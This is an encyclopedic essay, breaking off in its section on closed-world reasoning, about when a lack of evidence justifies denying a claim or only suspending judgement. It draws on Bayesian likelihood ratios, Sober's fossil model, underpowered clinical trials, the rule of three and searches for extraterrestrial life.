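# Absence of evidence, denial and agnosticism: what to believe about a claim that nothing supports

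## Not believing, denying and suspending judgement

One of the older problems in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, is what to believe about a claim that nothing supports. Nobody has observed the thing claimed, no record mentions it, and no argument for it has succeeded. Some philosophers hold that a reasonable person should then believe the claim is false. Others would leave the question open, and still others hold that a person may know the claim is true even without such support. Most of them argue about the existence of God, but the problem also arises for the side effects of a drug or the existence of the Loch Ness monster.

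Having no evidence for a claim sometimes justifies denying it and sometimes justifies only suspending judgement. The Daily Omnivore's *Argument from Ignorance* (2013) describes a man in a warehouse with a tin roof who cannot see out, hears no drops and concludes that it is not raining. He could be wrong if the rain were very soft or his hearing poor, but he can reasonably deny that it is raining. Now suppose he wonders whether a new storm broke out on Jupiter ten minutes ago. He has no evidence of that either, but light from Jupiter takes more than half an hour to arrive, so nobody on Earth could have evidence of the storm yet even if it exists. He should therefore neither affirm nor deny that there is a storm.

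### Three attitudes

A person who has considered a claim can believe it, deny it (believe that it is false) or suspend judgement (neither believe nor deny it). "I do not believe it" is true of her whether she denies the claim or suspends judgement. Ordinary English hides the difference, because "I don't think it's raining" usually conveys that the speaker thinks it isn't raining, although the words taken literally report only a missing belief. "I do not believe it" is also true of anyone who has never considered the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017) points out that if "atheist" meant anything that lacks a belief in God, babies, cats and rocks would count as atheists.

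Denying a claim carries a risk that suspending judgement does not. If the storm did break out, a man who denied it holds a false belief about Jupiter, while a man who suspended judgement has only missed a truth. So denial seems to need something in its favour, much as belief does. *Burden of Proof* (Walton, 1988) describes the "argument from ignorance" as a step from not being committed to a claim to being committed to its negation. Walton thinks this step is sometimes reasonable. *Arguing from Ignorance* (Cummings, 2020) quotes the philosopher Robinson, who thought it simply bad, since ignorance gives a good reason to suspend judgement and none to take a side. Robinson's view is right about Jupiter but looks too strict for the warehouse, where the man knows something about tin roofs and his own hearing.

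How to act on a claim is a separate question from whether to believe it. In one of Walton's examples, Larry picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded and sensibly handles it as though it were. Walton counts this as another reasonable argument from ignorance. Hinton (2018) objects in *On Arguments from Ignorance* that Larry may infer only that the gun *might* be loaded. Hinton adds that it is prudent not to stake a fortune on black at roulette, but that this gives nobody a reason to presume black will lose. Hinton seems to be right, since Larry can suspend judgement about whether the gun is loaded and still keep it pointed at the floor. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some devoted members of religious communities have only middling confidence that God exists. Their religious practice does not show whether they believe, deny or suspend judgement.

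### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

A person has an absence of evidence for a claim when she has not observed anything that supports it and nobody has given her anything that does. Evidence of absence is evidence that makes it more probable that the thing does not exist or did not happen. The two are different, but absence of evidence can also be evidence of absence, despite the familiar slogan that it is not. The Jupiter example has only an absence of evidence, while the silence under the tin roof is also evidence that there is no rain, because rain would be heard.

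Whether a lack of evidence justifies denying a claim depends on whether the person would have noticed evidence if the claim were true. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) illustrates this with a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. The shopper smells nothing and begins to think that the shop has none, but then wonders whether their nose is at fault. They pick up a mandarin, smell it perfectly well, and become confident that there are no durians nearby. The mandarin provided no information about the shop's stock, but it showed that the shopper's sense of smell was working, which turned a mere lack of evidence into a reason for denial.

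The phrase "there is no evidence that" hides this difference, which can do harm in medicine. Cummings imagines a cholesterol drug that a company has tested on 10,000 people in five countries, with a panel of independent experts reviewing the results. If the panel reports no evidence of harm, patients have a good reason to think the drug is safe. But a company that had never tested its drug could truthfully use the same words. Some of the 879 members of the British public in a study by Cummings were wary of the phrase. One had read that there was no evidence that scrapie, a disease of sheep, could pass to humans, and replied that this left her in doubt, so she did not know. Cummings thinks such replies set too high a standard for knowledge. Perhaps some do, but a reader who does not know how hard anyone has looked is entitled to be in doubt. How much a failed search should count is a separate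 question about probabilities.

### Whether it is true and whether anyone knows

The number of people in Paris at noon on the first day of 1500 was either odd or even. Nobody knows which and nobody will find out, but our ignorance is no reason to favour odd over even.

The question "Does God exist?" has two direct answers, yes and no. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "No one knows" is not a direct answer, and neither is the reply that no one has ever established that God exists. Both replies describe the state of human knowledge. A person who gives either one has not yet said whether they believe that God exists, deny it or suspend judgement.

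The word "agnosticism" relates to both questions. The English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley coined "agnostic" in the nineteenth century, and explained in 1884 that he meant it for people who, like himself, confessed to being "hopelessly ignorant" about many things on which theologians and metaphysicians were confident. But he often used "agnosticism" for a principle of intellectual conduct, that it is wrong to say one knows or believes a claim without logically satisfactory evidence for it. He thought that neither belief in God nor denial of God met this standard, and concluded that people ought to suspend judgement.

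Later writers used the name "agnosticism" for different parts of that argument. Some used it for the conclusion, which is a state of mind. *Default Agnosticism* (2021), for instance, defines a theist as someone who affirms that there is at least one god, an atheist as someone who denies it, and an agnostic as someone who has considered the matter and withholds judgement. Other writers used the name for the premise that nobody knows whether there is a God, which is a thesis about knowledge. Stronger versions of the thesis hold that neither belief nor denial is justified, or that neither is even probable.

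A person can be agnostic in one sense and not the other. An atheist who denies that God exists, but thinks nobody can know such things, accepts the thesis without suspending judgement. Someone who has no opinion on whether a bridge is safe, but is sure that the engineers know, suspends judgement and rejects the thesis. Here "agnosticism" means suspension of judgement unless otherwise noted.

In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford argued for a related principle that is better known than Huxley's, that it is always wrong for anyone to believe anything on insufficient evidence. His example was a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them without ordering an inspection, and sends the ship to sea full of emigrants, where it sinks. Clifford held that the owner had no right to believe the ship was sound, and would have been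 just as guilty if it had arrived safely.

Clifford's rule forbids the shipowner to believe that his ship is sound, but it doesn't settle whether he should deny it or suspend judgement until someone inspects the ship. Denial is a belief too, so the rule allows him to deny that the ship is sound only if he has sufficient evidence that it is unsound. The same question arises in disputes about existence. Huxley could conclude from his principle that he should suspend judgement about God only because he held that the evidence against God is also inadequate. A person who thinks that the lack of evidence for God is adequate evidence against God can follow Clifford's rule and be an atheist.

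### Degrees of belief

Belief, denial and suspension are coarse categories, and much of the argument uses a finer scale. On this approach a person's confidence in a claim is a probability between 0 (certainty that it is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). The prior probability of a claim is how probable it is before one counts the evidence in question. Bayes' theorem, a basic result of probability theory, fixes how the evidence should then change it. The theorem is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 20%, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Writing $H$ for the claim and $E$ for the evidence:

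$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

The left-hand side gives the odds after the evidence. The right-hand side is the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false.

Suppose it rains on one day in five, so the prior odds of rain are 1 to 4. A colleague walks into the warehouse in a wet coat. Colleagues arrive in wet coats on 60% of rainy days and, because of a leaking hose in the yard, on 5% of dry days. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 5, or 12. Multiplying the prior odds by 12 gives odds of 12 to 4, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. Counting days gives the same answer. Out of 100 days, 20 are rainy and 80 are dry. Coats are wet on 12 of the rainy days and 4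 of the dry days, so 12 of the 16 wet-coat days are rainy.

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds, and one below 1 lowers them. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, as the lack of any sign from Jupiter does. The prior matters as much as the ratio. Someone in a desert who starts from odds of 1 to 100 should move to 12 to 100 given the same coat, a probability of about 11%. Two people can therefore agree on what the evidence is and how strong it is, and still reach very different probabilities.

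The three attitudes correspond only roughly to points on the scale. Low probabilities go with denial and high ones with belief, but there is no agreed point at which belief begins. It is probably not just above one half, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people who do not believe in God think it more likely than not that God exists. Suspending judgement is also not the same as assigning a probability of one half. A person can have good reasons to give a hidden coin exactly that chance of showing heads, while someone asked about the storm on Jupiter may have no particular number to offer.

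### Why existence claims cause the trouble

One observation can show that a thing exists, but showing that it doesn't exist means ruling it out everywhere it could be. This is easy for some claims. *Reasoning about knowledge using defeasible logic* borrows an example from the logician Donald Nute, in which someone looks in the refrigerator, sees no milk, and so has a good reason to believe that there is none. The refrigerator is small and milk is easy to see. A failed search is weaker evidence when the place to search is the whole universe, or when the thing is harder to detect. Denying all gods is harder still, because the atheist has to reject every candidate on a list with no obvious end. *Default Agnosticism* defines agnosticism so that a person who rejects Zeus and Thor, but is undecided about one other god and affirms none, is still an agnostic.

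The argument so far favours suspending judgement. But *Default Agnosticism* also discusses an example from the philosopher Robert McLaughlin, the claim that a three-headed hippogriff is alive and well on the fifth planet of the Vega system. If it were there, nobody on Earth would expect to have heard of it. We have no more evidence about the hippogriff than about the storm on Jupiter, yet most people would deny that it exists as readily as they deny Santa Claus. Either they are being hasty, or something other than a failed search justifies their denial. Philosophers who compare God to such creatures rely on this readiness to deny, and their opponents reply that the comparison is unfair. Many believers would also reject the premise that nothing supports God's existence, since they think that the order of the universe or their own religious experience is evidence.

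The questions that follow from this conflict build on one another. When does a failed search count against a claim, and how strongly? When may one argue from ignorance, or from the silence of the records? Should one deny an existence claim that has no evidence, or leave it open? Are teapots in space and hippogriffs so improbable to begin with that no search is necessary? Who has the burden of proof, the duty to support a position or give it up? If neither side has evidence, how confident should one be, and is agnosticism required, permitted or a mistake? Does knowledge always need evidence? If not, can someone know that a disputed claim is true without evidence for it?

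## When a failed search counts against a claim

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" dates from an 1895 argument about boulders in England that did not match the local rock, according to Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*. Most geologists thought glaciers had carried the boulders. Henry Howorth thought Danish pirates had brought them as anchors, and asked where the glacier's moraine was, the bank of debris that a glacier leaves at its front. Thomas Sheppard replied that geologists had already identified a possible moraine, and that the ice sheet could have existed without one. He credited the slogan to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell argued from an absence of evidence. Some geologists believed that the sea had once covered the land and that drifting ice had dropped the boulders. Bell objected that the sea would have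 left traces all over the country, and that hardly any had turned up.

Bell could consistently hold both views if a glacier might well leave no moraine that anyone would find, but a sea would almost certainly leave traces. The philosopher Elliott Sober quantified this difference in "Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence" (2009).

### The Law of Likelihood

Sober starts from what the philosopher Ian Hacking named the Law of Likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable given the first than given the second, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. The law leaves out the prior odds, so it is not enough to determine which hypothesis to believe.

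Taken literally, the slogan conflicts with this law. Let $E$ be the event that a search finds something and $H$ the claim at issue. A completed search either finds something or doesn't, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If success is more probable when $H$ is true, failure must be less probable when $H$ is true:

$$P(E \mid H) > P(E \mid \text{not-}H) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad P(\text{not-}E \mid H) < P(\text{not-}E \mid \text{not-}H)$$

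Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls this the "risk principle", because an experiment that could confirm a hypothesis must also risk disconfirming it. If tracks in the snow would be evidence that a bear came, untouched snow must be at least some evidence that none did. But the principle does not determine how strong that evidence is, and it can be much stronger or weaker than the evidence the tracks would have provided.

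### Sober's fossils

Sober's main example compares the hypothesis that two living species have a common ancestor with the hypothesis that their ancestries are separate. If evolution is gradual, common ancestry guarantees that forms intermediate between the two species once existed. Under separate ancestry, such forms might still have existed, with probability $q$ less than 1. Let $a$ be the chance that people would have observed a fossil intermediate by now if intermediates existed, and assume that $a$ is the same under both hypotheses.

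The probability of finding an intermediate is then $a$ under common ancestry and $qa$ under separate ancestry. Dividing one by the other gives the strength of a find as evidence for common ancestry:

$$\frac{a}{qa} = \frac{1}{q}$$

The probability of not finding one is $1-a$ under common ancestry and $1-qa$ under separate ancestry. The strength of a failed search as evidence for separate ancestry is therefore:

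$$\frac{1-qa}{1-a}$$

Suppose there are 100 pairs of species with a common ancestor and 100 pairs without one. If $q = 0.2$ and the fossil record is poor, with $a = 0.1$, searches will find intermediates for 10 of the first hundred and 2 of the second, a ratio of 5. They will fail for 90 and 98 pairs, a ratio of only about 1.09. With an excellent record, $a = 0.95$, they will succeed for 95 and 19 pairs, still a ratio of 5, but fail for 5 and 81, a ratio of 16.2.

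| Chance $a$ of observing an intermediate that existed | Strength of a find, for common ancestry | Strength of a failed search, for separate ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 16.2 |

For someone who starts at 50%, a find in either record raises the probability of common ancestry to 83%. A failed search lowers it to 48% in the poor record and to about 6% in the excellent one. Sober takes the slogan to mean that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence, and says that people round a small difference down to none.

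The two strengths are equal when

$$\frac{1-qa}{1-a} = \frac{1}{q}$$

Multiplying out gives $q - q^2a = 1 - a$, so $a(1-q^2) = 1-q$, and dividing both sides by $1-q^2 = (1-q)(1+q)$ leaves

$$a = \frac{1}{1+q}$$

With $q = 0.2$, the crossover is about 0.83. If the chance of observing an intermediate is higher than that, a failed search is stronger evidence than a find would have been. The crossover is never below one half, because $q$ is at most 1. So when a search would probably miss its target, a find is always stronger evidence than a failed search.

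The slogan is exactly right when the failed search has a ratio of 1. That requires $1-qa = 1-a$, and since $q$ is less than 1, $a$ must be 0, which means that nobody looked or that nobody who looked could have seen anything. Strevens gives the example of an expedition whose truck broke down on the way to the fossil beds. Its leader comes home without a fossil, but this is no evidence about ancestry.

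The model also shows why "nobody has observed an intermediate" is a weaker statement than "there was no intermediate". If palaeontologists knew that no intermediate had ever existed, they could rule out common ancestry by gradual evolution, because that hypothesis gives the absence of intermediates a probability of zero. After a failed search, they know only that they did not observe one. They would also expect this if the intermediates existed but left no fossils, or left them where nobody has looked. The two statements are almost equally strong evidence only when $a$ is close to 1.

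More searching can raise $a$. If each expedition independently has a 10% chance of finding an existing intermediate, ten failures in a row give a ratio of about 2.5, seventeen give a ratio of 5, and thirty give a ratio of about 19. But the expeditions may not be independent. Suppose the animal had a soft body and there is only a 30% chance that it left any fossil. Then $a$ can never rise above 0.3, and the ratio can never rise above about 1.34, however many expeditions fail. Anyone arguing from a long series of failures therefore has to show that the searches did not all share the same weakness.

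Some philosophers say that we may deny an unsupported claim only if we would probably have evidence for it if it were true. In Sober's terms, they require a high $a$.

### Nets that let the small fish through

Sober assumes that the chance of observing an intermediate does not depend on which hypothesis is true. He uses an example from the English astronomer Arthur Eddington to warn about what happens when the method of observation selects the results. Somebody drags a net through a lake and catches twenty fish, all longer than ten inches. One hypothesis is that every fish in the lake is that long, and another is that only half of them are. If the net catches fish of all sizes, a catch of only long fish is certain under the first hypothesis and has a probability of about one in a million under the second. If the holes in the net are so wide that shorter fish slip through, every catch will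 consist of long fish whatever is in the lake. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so the catch does not favour either hypothesis.

As a search for small fish, this is a case of $a = 0$, even though the fisherman worked hard and caught plenty. The effort matters only if it could have turned up the thing in question. The catch also does not support the first hypothesis over the second, because the net would have brought up long fish in either case. It is easy to miss this by reasoning in steps, from the catch to the presence of long fish in the lake, and from there to the first hypothesis, which predicts them.

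*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) describes a similar failure. Normally, bear tracks around a cabin are evidence that a bear has visited, and smooth snow is evidence that none has. But if a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, the snow will be smooth whether or not a bear came, so smooth snow is no longer evidence either way. Stephens's example can be extended. If the friend also stamped fake tracks into the snow on nights without bears, smooth snow would be evidence that a bear had come.

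Stephens derives the general result that looking for evidence of a claim and failing to find it always lowers the claim's probability, given three assumptions. First, the person is not already certain of the claim. Second, she is more likely to find the evidence if the claim is true than if it is false. Third, she takes into account everything relevant that she knows, including what she knows about her friend. A person who never looked does not meet the second assumption, because she has almost no chance of seeing tracks whether or not the claim is true.

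One of Stephens's cases is from June 2002, when the US Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld, used the slogan about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Stephens answers that if inspectors were more likely to find suspicious buildings when there were weapons, their failure to find any was evidence that there were none. This is correct, but how much the failure should have moved anyone depends on how good the inspections were, and when Rumsfeld spoke the United Nations inspectors had been out of the country for more than three years. Suppose that an inspection would have found existing weapons half the time. A failed inspection would then be twice as likely if there were no weapons as if there were, and an official who had been 90% sure of the weapons should come down to about 82%. The official has received evidence of absence and should still believe that the weapons exist. Stephens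 allows for this. His argument refutes the slogan, but it does not justify denial, because it does not fix the size of the change or settle what to believe once all the other evidence is in.

### Must scientists agree on the strength?

Strevens accepts Sober's mathematics but disagrees with him about what people mean by the slogan. Statisticians have printed it on T-shirts, though if Sober is right, it is false by their own standards. Strevens suggests they mean that absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence, where evidence is objective to the extent that scientists agree on the relevant likelihoods, or at least on their ratio.

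Finding a fossil and not finding one then differ in kind, because only the weight of a failure depends on $a$. Two palaeontologists might agree that $q = 0.2$ but disagree about the fossil record, one putting $a$ at 0.1 and the other at 0.95. If an intermediate turns up, $a$ cancels out of the ratio, and both count the find as favouring common ancestry 5 to 1. If nothing turns up, $a$ stays in the ratio, and they count the failure as favouring separate ancestry by 1.09 to 1 and 16.2 to 1 respectively. To settle their disagreement, they would need to know where the animal lived, what ate it and how often its remains fossilised. They already agree that the failure favours separate ancestry, but Strevens thinks agreement about the direction is worthless without some agreement about the amount. They would not know whether to conclude that the intermediates never existed or that nobody had looked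 hard enough.

This account explains well why failed searches cause so many arguments, but it is too strict as a general rule. Its most awkward consequence, as Strevens points out, is that no amount of fruitless searching would count as scientific evidence against an existence claim unless the search covered every possible place. He concedes that this may "go a little too far".

In the cabin example without the friend, people will disagree about the exact chance that a visiting bear leaves visible tracks in fresh snow, but hardly anyone would put it below 90%. The strength of a failed search always rises with $a$, so they can agree on a minimum strength without agreeing on an exact number. In Sober's model with $q = 0.2$, everyone who puts $a$ at 0.9 or more has to give a failed search a ratio of at least 8.2. Finds, likewise, are only as objective as $q$. Strevens thinks scientists can agree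 on $q$ when they compare common ancestry with a particular theory of separate ancestry. That seems right, but they have to reach that agreement too.

### Absence as a working assumption

Brewer thinks that Sober's analysis leaves out a legitimate practice. Geologists' estimates of when plate tectonics began range from less than a billion years ago to about four billion. Blueschist and some other rocks probably form only where one plate slides beneath another. Apart from a few disputed cases, these rocks are missing from the record before the Neoproterozoic, which began about a billion years ago. The geologist Robert Stern infers from this that plate tectonics was not operating just before then. But evidence from so long ago is hard to find, so $a$ seems low, and on Sober's analysis the missing rocks should hardly count.

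Brewer's "Pragmatic View" is that geologists should still treat the gap as evidence of absence, because this provides a framework for testing auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions that connect a theory with what one would expect to observe. Stern's inference requires that old blueschist would have survived, so his opponents have to explain the gap. Perhaps the blueschist eroded, or a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster, or plates in those days slid under one another without making blueschist. Geologists can investigate each suggestion and learn something about the early Earth whatever the result.

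The history of the debate fits this description, but it doesn't show that the gap is stronger evidence than Sober would allow. Stern gives two arguments for absence. The first is that erosion would have affected the different rocks differently, so if it had destroyed most of them, their frequencies would no longer rise and fall together as they do. The second is that signs of plate tectonics survive from an earlier period, around two billion years ago, and from a later one, so they should have survived from the time in between. Both arguments could fail, for example if some catastrophe destroyed all the rocks alike. But if they succeed, they show that $a$ is high after all, and Sober's analysis already counts the gap as strong evidence in that case.

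If they fail, the scaffold gives geologists a reason to investigate but not to believe. A geologist who suspends judgement can study the survival of blueschist as well as one who denies that there were plates, and a geologist who thinks plate tectonics is very old has the strongest motive to do so. Acting as if something is absent can also prevent inquiry. Brewer mentions the coelacanth, a fish that disappears from the fossil record in the Cretaceous, the last period of the dinosaurs. Scientists thought it had died out then, so they had no reason to look for it, but in 1938 somebody caught a live one off South Africa.

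### Trials that were too small

In medicine, $a$ is called the power of a clinical trial, which is the chance that the trial will give a statistically significant result if the treatment has an effect of a stated size. By convention, a result is significant if equally good treatments would show a difference at least as large as the one observed less than 5% of the time. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, complained that doctors called trials without a significant result "negative", as though those trials had shown that a treatment did not work. In one survey of 71 such trials, only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments.

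One trial compared the drug octreotide with injections into the vein for patients bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100. With that number, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. It found no significant difference, and they concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

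The Law of Likelihood shows how bad this inference was. If there was no difference, a non-significant result had a probability of 95%, because 5% of such trials give a false alarm. If the worthwhile difference existed, the probability was also 95%. The ratio is exactly 1, so the result was no evidence for or against that difference, as in Strevens's example of the broken-down truck. *Replication of null results* points out that a trial with 80% power, a common target, misses a real difference 20% of the time. With that power, the ratio would have been 95 to 20, or nearly 5 to 1 in favour of no difference. With 90% power, it would have been 9.5 to 1.

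The data from a weak trial contain more information than whether the result was significant. Altman and Bland recommend looking at the confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well. For the octreotide trial, it included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points, so the trial gave some evidence against enormous differences but very little against useful ones. Small trials can also be more informative when combined. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack, only five found a significant effect, but the 24 together showed that the treatment cut deaths by 22%. Doctors who counted 19 failures against 5 successes were counting trials that had little chance of detecting the effect, and the drug's value went unrecognised for a long time.

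Another remedy is to report a Bayes factor, which is a likelihood ratio that averages over the possible sizes of the effect. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* counts a result as evidence of absence if the data are less than a third as probable given an effect as given no effect, and as mere absence of evidence if they are about equally probable either way. The cut-off of one third is a convention, but the scale makes it hard to confuse the two kinds of result.

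### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death might conclude that the operation is safe. If the true risk of death is $p$, the chance that $n$ patients in a row survive is $(1-p)^n$. The largest risk that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is the one for which

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

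By the rule of three, if no events occur in $n$ patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, at a time when many were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. A hundred operations without a death are compatible with a risk of up to 3%. The imaginary cholesterol drug that Cummings's experts cleared after tests on 10,000 people could still do some particular harm to 3 people in 10,000, or 300 people if a million took it.

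The rule assumes that doctors would have noticed every event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers of a report of no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The bound doubles to $6/n$ if the researchers would have recorded only half of the events, and there is no bound if they would have recorded none.

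The bound can also be far too high, because the rule leaves out what people knew beforehand. If ten people drink a glass of water and nobody's hair turns green, the exact formula allows a risk of up to 26%, though nobody believes the risk is that high. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such cautious bounds can do damage when people use them in later decisions, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative", which means putting what one knows into the prior probability. An upper bound on a risk is also a poor estimate of the risk itself. Drug regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that came to light only after a drug went on sale, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* this can make some of them look more common than they are.

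### Searching for life elsewhere

The astronomer Carl Sagan used the slogan against people who conclude that there is no intelligent life on other planets because nobody has found any. Stephens replies that the silence is evidence against such life, provided that a search is more likely to pick up a signal if such life exists. Grimaldi (2026), in *Undetected past contacts with technological species*, argues that the lack of detections since searches began in 1960 limits how common *detectable* signs of technology can be, but does not constrain whether extraterrestrial technology exists. Signals may have reached Earth at wavelengths that nobody was monitoring, or too faintly for the instruments, or astronomers may have recorded them without recognising them as artificial. Stephens is right that the silence counts against extraterrestrial intelligence, because evidence that detectable civilisations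 are rare makes it a little less probable that any civilisations exist, but Grimaldi is right that the effect may be tiny.

A failed search can set a tight limit when the question is narrow. *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) estimates that radio searches aimed at particular stars also covered about 301,000 others in the background, and applies the rule of three. Three divided by 301,000 is about one in 100,000, so at most about one star in 100,000 has a transmitter that broadcasts more or less all the time and that the searches would have detected. This limit doesn't cover civilisations that broadcast for an hour every century.

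Planned telescopes will search the atmospheres of planets around other stars for gases that living things produce. One of them, the American Habitable Worlds Observatory, would examine about 25 planets similar to Earth. *Habitable Worlds Observatory Living Worlds Working Group* (2026) calculates that if it found no sign of life on any of them, we could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of such planets have observable life, though the paper's formula gives a little over 11%. *What if we find nothing?* (Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard of 99.9% confidence. It finds that about 40 planets without a sign of life would bring the upper limit on that share down to 20%, and about 80 would bring it down to 10%. Six planets, the expected yield of the smaller version of a proposed European telescope, would leave it at 57%.

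These figures assume that every observation is perfect. Angerhausen and colleagues also consider a pessimistic case in which 20% of the planets that look lifeless really have the feature. The best estimate of how common the feature is can then never fall below 20%, however many planets the telescope examines. Missing one inhabited planet in five is a much less serious error, because it raises the limit by only a quarter compared with a perfect telescope, and observing more planets lowers that limit. Astronomers therefore need to know which kind of error they face before they pay for a longer survey. Including planets of the wrong type in the sample also does less harm, since even if half of the planets do not belong there, doubling the number of observations makes up for it.

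They also warn against asking what fraction of planets have life, because no telescope could rule out microbes deep underground. It is better to ask how many planets show both methane and oxygen above a certain level, since a telescope can give a clear yes or no for each planet. A failed search then counts heavily against the claim that many planets show both gases, but only lightly against the claim most people care about, that many planets have life.

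Even with perfect observations, the strength of the evidence depends on what "there is life" predicts. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (Kipping, 2026) compares the hypothesis that the fraction of planets with a sign of life is zero with the hypothesis that it is above zero. The second hypothesis gives no definite probability to an empty survey, because the fraction could be 90% or one in a billion, so one has to average over the possible fractions. If every fraction is equally likely beforehand, an empty survey of $N$ planets has a probability of $1/(N+1)$ on the second hypothesis and 1 on the first, so it favours the first by a ratio of $N+1$. Kipping requires a ratio of 10 for strong evidence, which takes nine planets, and 25 planets give 26. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative, puts more weight on fractions near zero and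 near one. The ratio for 25 planets is then about 9, and strong evidence takes 32 planets. A third prior, which makes every possible number of positive results equally likely, gives about 5 for 25 planets. This supports Strevens's complaint better than his own fossil example does, because astronomers could agree about everything the telescope does and still disagree about what its failure to find life shows.

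Kipping's results show, more surprisingly, that a successful search can be weaker evidence than a failed one. In Sober's model, a find is never mistaken, and failure is usually the weaker evidence. But the gases astronomers look for can also form without life, and there are at least three known ways for oxygen to do so. Suppose astronomers don't know how often such false signs occur and treat every rate as equally likely beforehand. If all 25 planets show the sign, the ratio in favour of life is only about 3.9, compared with 26 against it if none of them do. To reach 10, the telescope would have to find the sign on all of 12,366 planets. This result depends on allowing that lifeless planets might nearly always show the sign. If astronomers knew the rate of false signs and it was below about 87%, then 25 positive results out of 25 would be strong evidence of life.

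## Arguments from ignorance and from silence

Logic textbooks usually class "nobody has found any, so there are none" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance, even though doctors and astronomers reason this way whenever a good search finds nothing. John Locke introduced the Latin name, *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He used it for a debating tactic in which a speaker tells his opponent to accept his proof or come up with a better one. The opponent's failure to think of a better proof doesn't show that the speaker's is any good. Later logicians gave the name to any inference that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false, or false because nobody has shown it to be true.

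Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. The first is absurd but the second may be quite good, so an argument can't be bad merely because it starts from what nobody has shown. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, had already concluded that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. The ghost argument is weak because nobody has a test that would reliably detect ghosts and ghosts are improbable to begin with.

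Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, tries to separate reasonable arguments of this kind from fallacious ones, and counts those used in the Salem witchcraft trials as fallacious. Elsewhere he discusses a textbook example in which the FBI investigates Mr X at length, finds no evidence that he is a communist, and concludes that he probably isn't one. Walton finds this inference reasonable because it combines ignorance about Mr X with knowledge of how thorough the investigation was.

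People also sometimes treat a lack of evidence for a claim as evidence that the claim is true. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage on the West Coast was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He took it to mean that enemy agents were holding back for a coordinated strike like Pearl Harbor. But the lack of sabotage could support his theory only if it was more likely with hidden saboteurs than without them. Without saboteurs it was certain, so it could not be evidence for a plot. Warren could have said that a patient enemy would also hold back, but that would only make the lack of sabotage weak evidence against a plot.

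### Closed worlds

In another of Walton's examples, a traveller wants to know whether the 13:00 train from London King's Cross to Newcastle stops at Hatfield. The timetable does not mention Hatfield. It also doesn't state that the train goes straight through, but the traveller concludes that it does, because timetables list every stop:

1. If the train stopped at Hatfield, the timetable would list Hatfield.
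2. The timetable does not list Hatfield.
3. So the train does not stop at Hatfield.

The argument is valid because the third statement must be true if the first two are. Anyone can check the second by reading the page, so the doubt is about the first. Computer scientists call the first statement the closed-world assumption, which means that a body of information contains every truth of a certain kind, so anything it leaves out is false. Mazor connects this with a definition by the linguist Benoît de Cornulier. John knows *whether* a claim is true if he would know it were it true, and he knows that he would. He therefore needs no separate sign that the claim is false. For example, he can say that he has never met a woman before because he doesn't remember her and knows he would remember her face.

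Computer programs routinely use the assumption. *A Formal Representation of the WHO and UNICEF Estimates* describes a program that reproduces official estimates of vaccination rates. In one example, its database contains a government report of 97% and a survey result of 85% for Egypt in 2006. The program uses the survey figure unless it can show that the survey supports the report. It can't, so it estimates 85%. If somebody had forgotten to enter a fact that would have changed the result, the program would still have produced 85%, with no sign that anything was missing.

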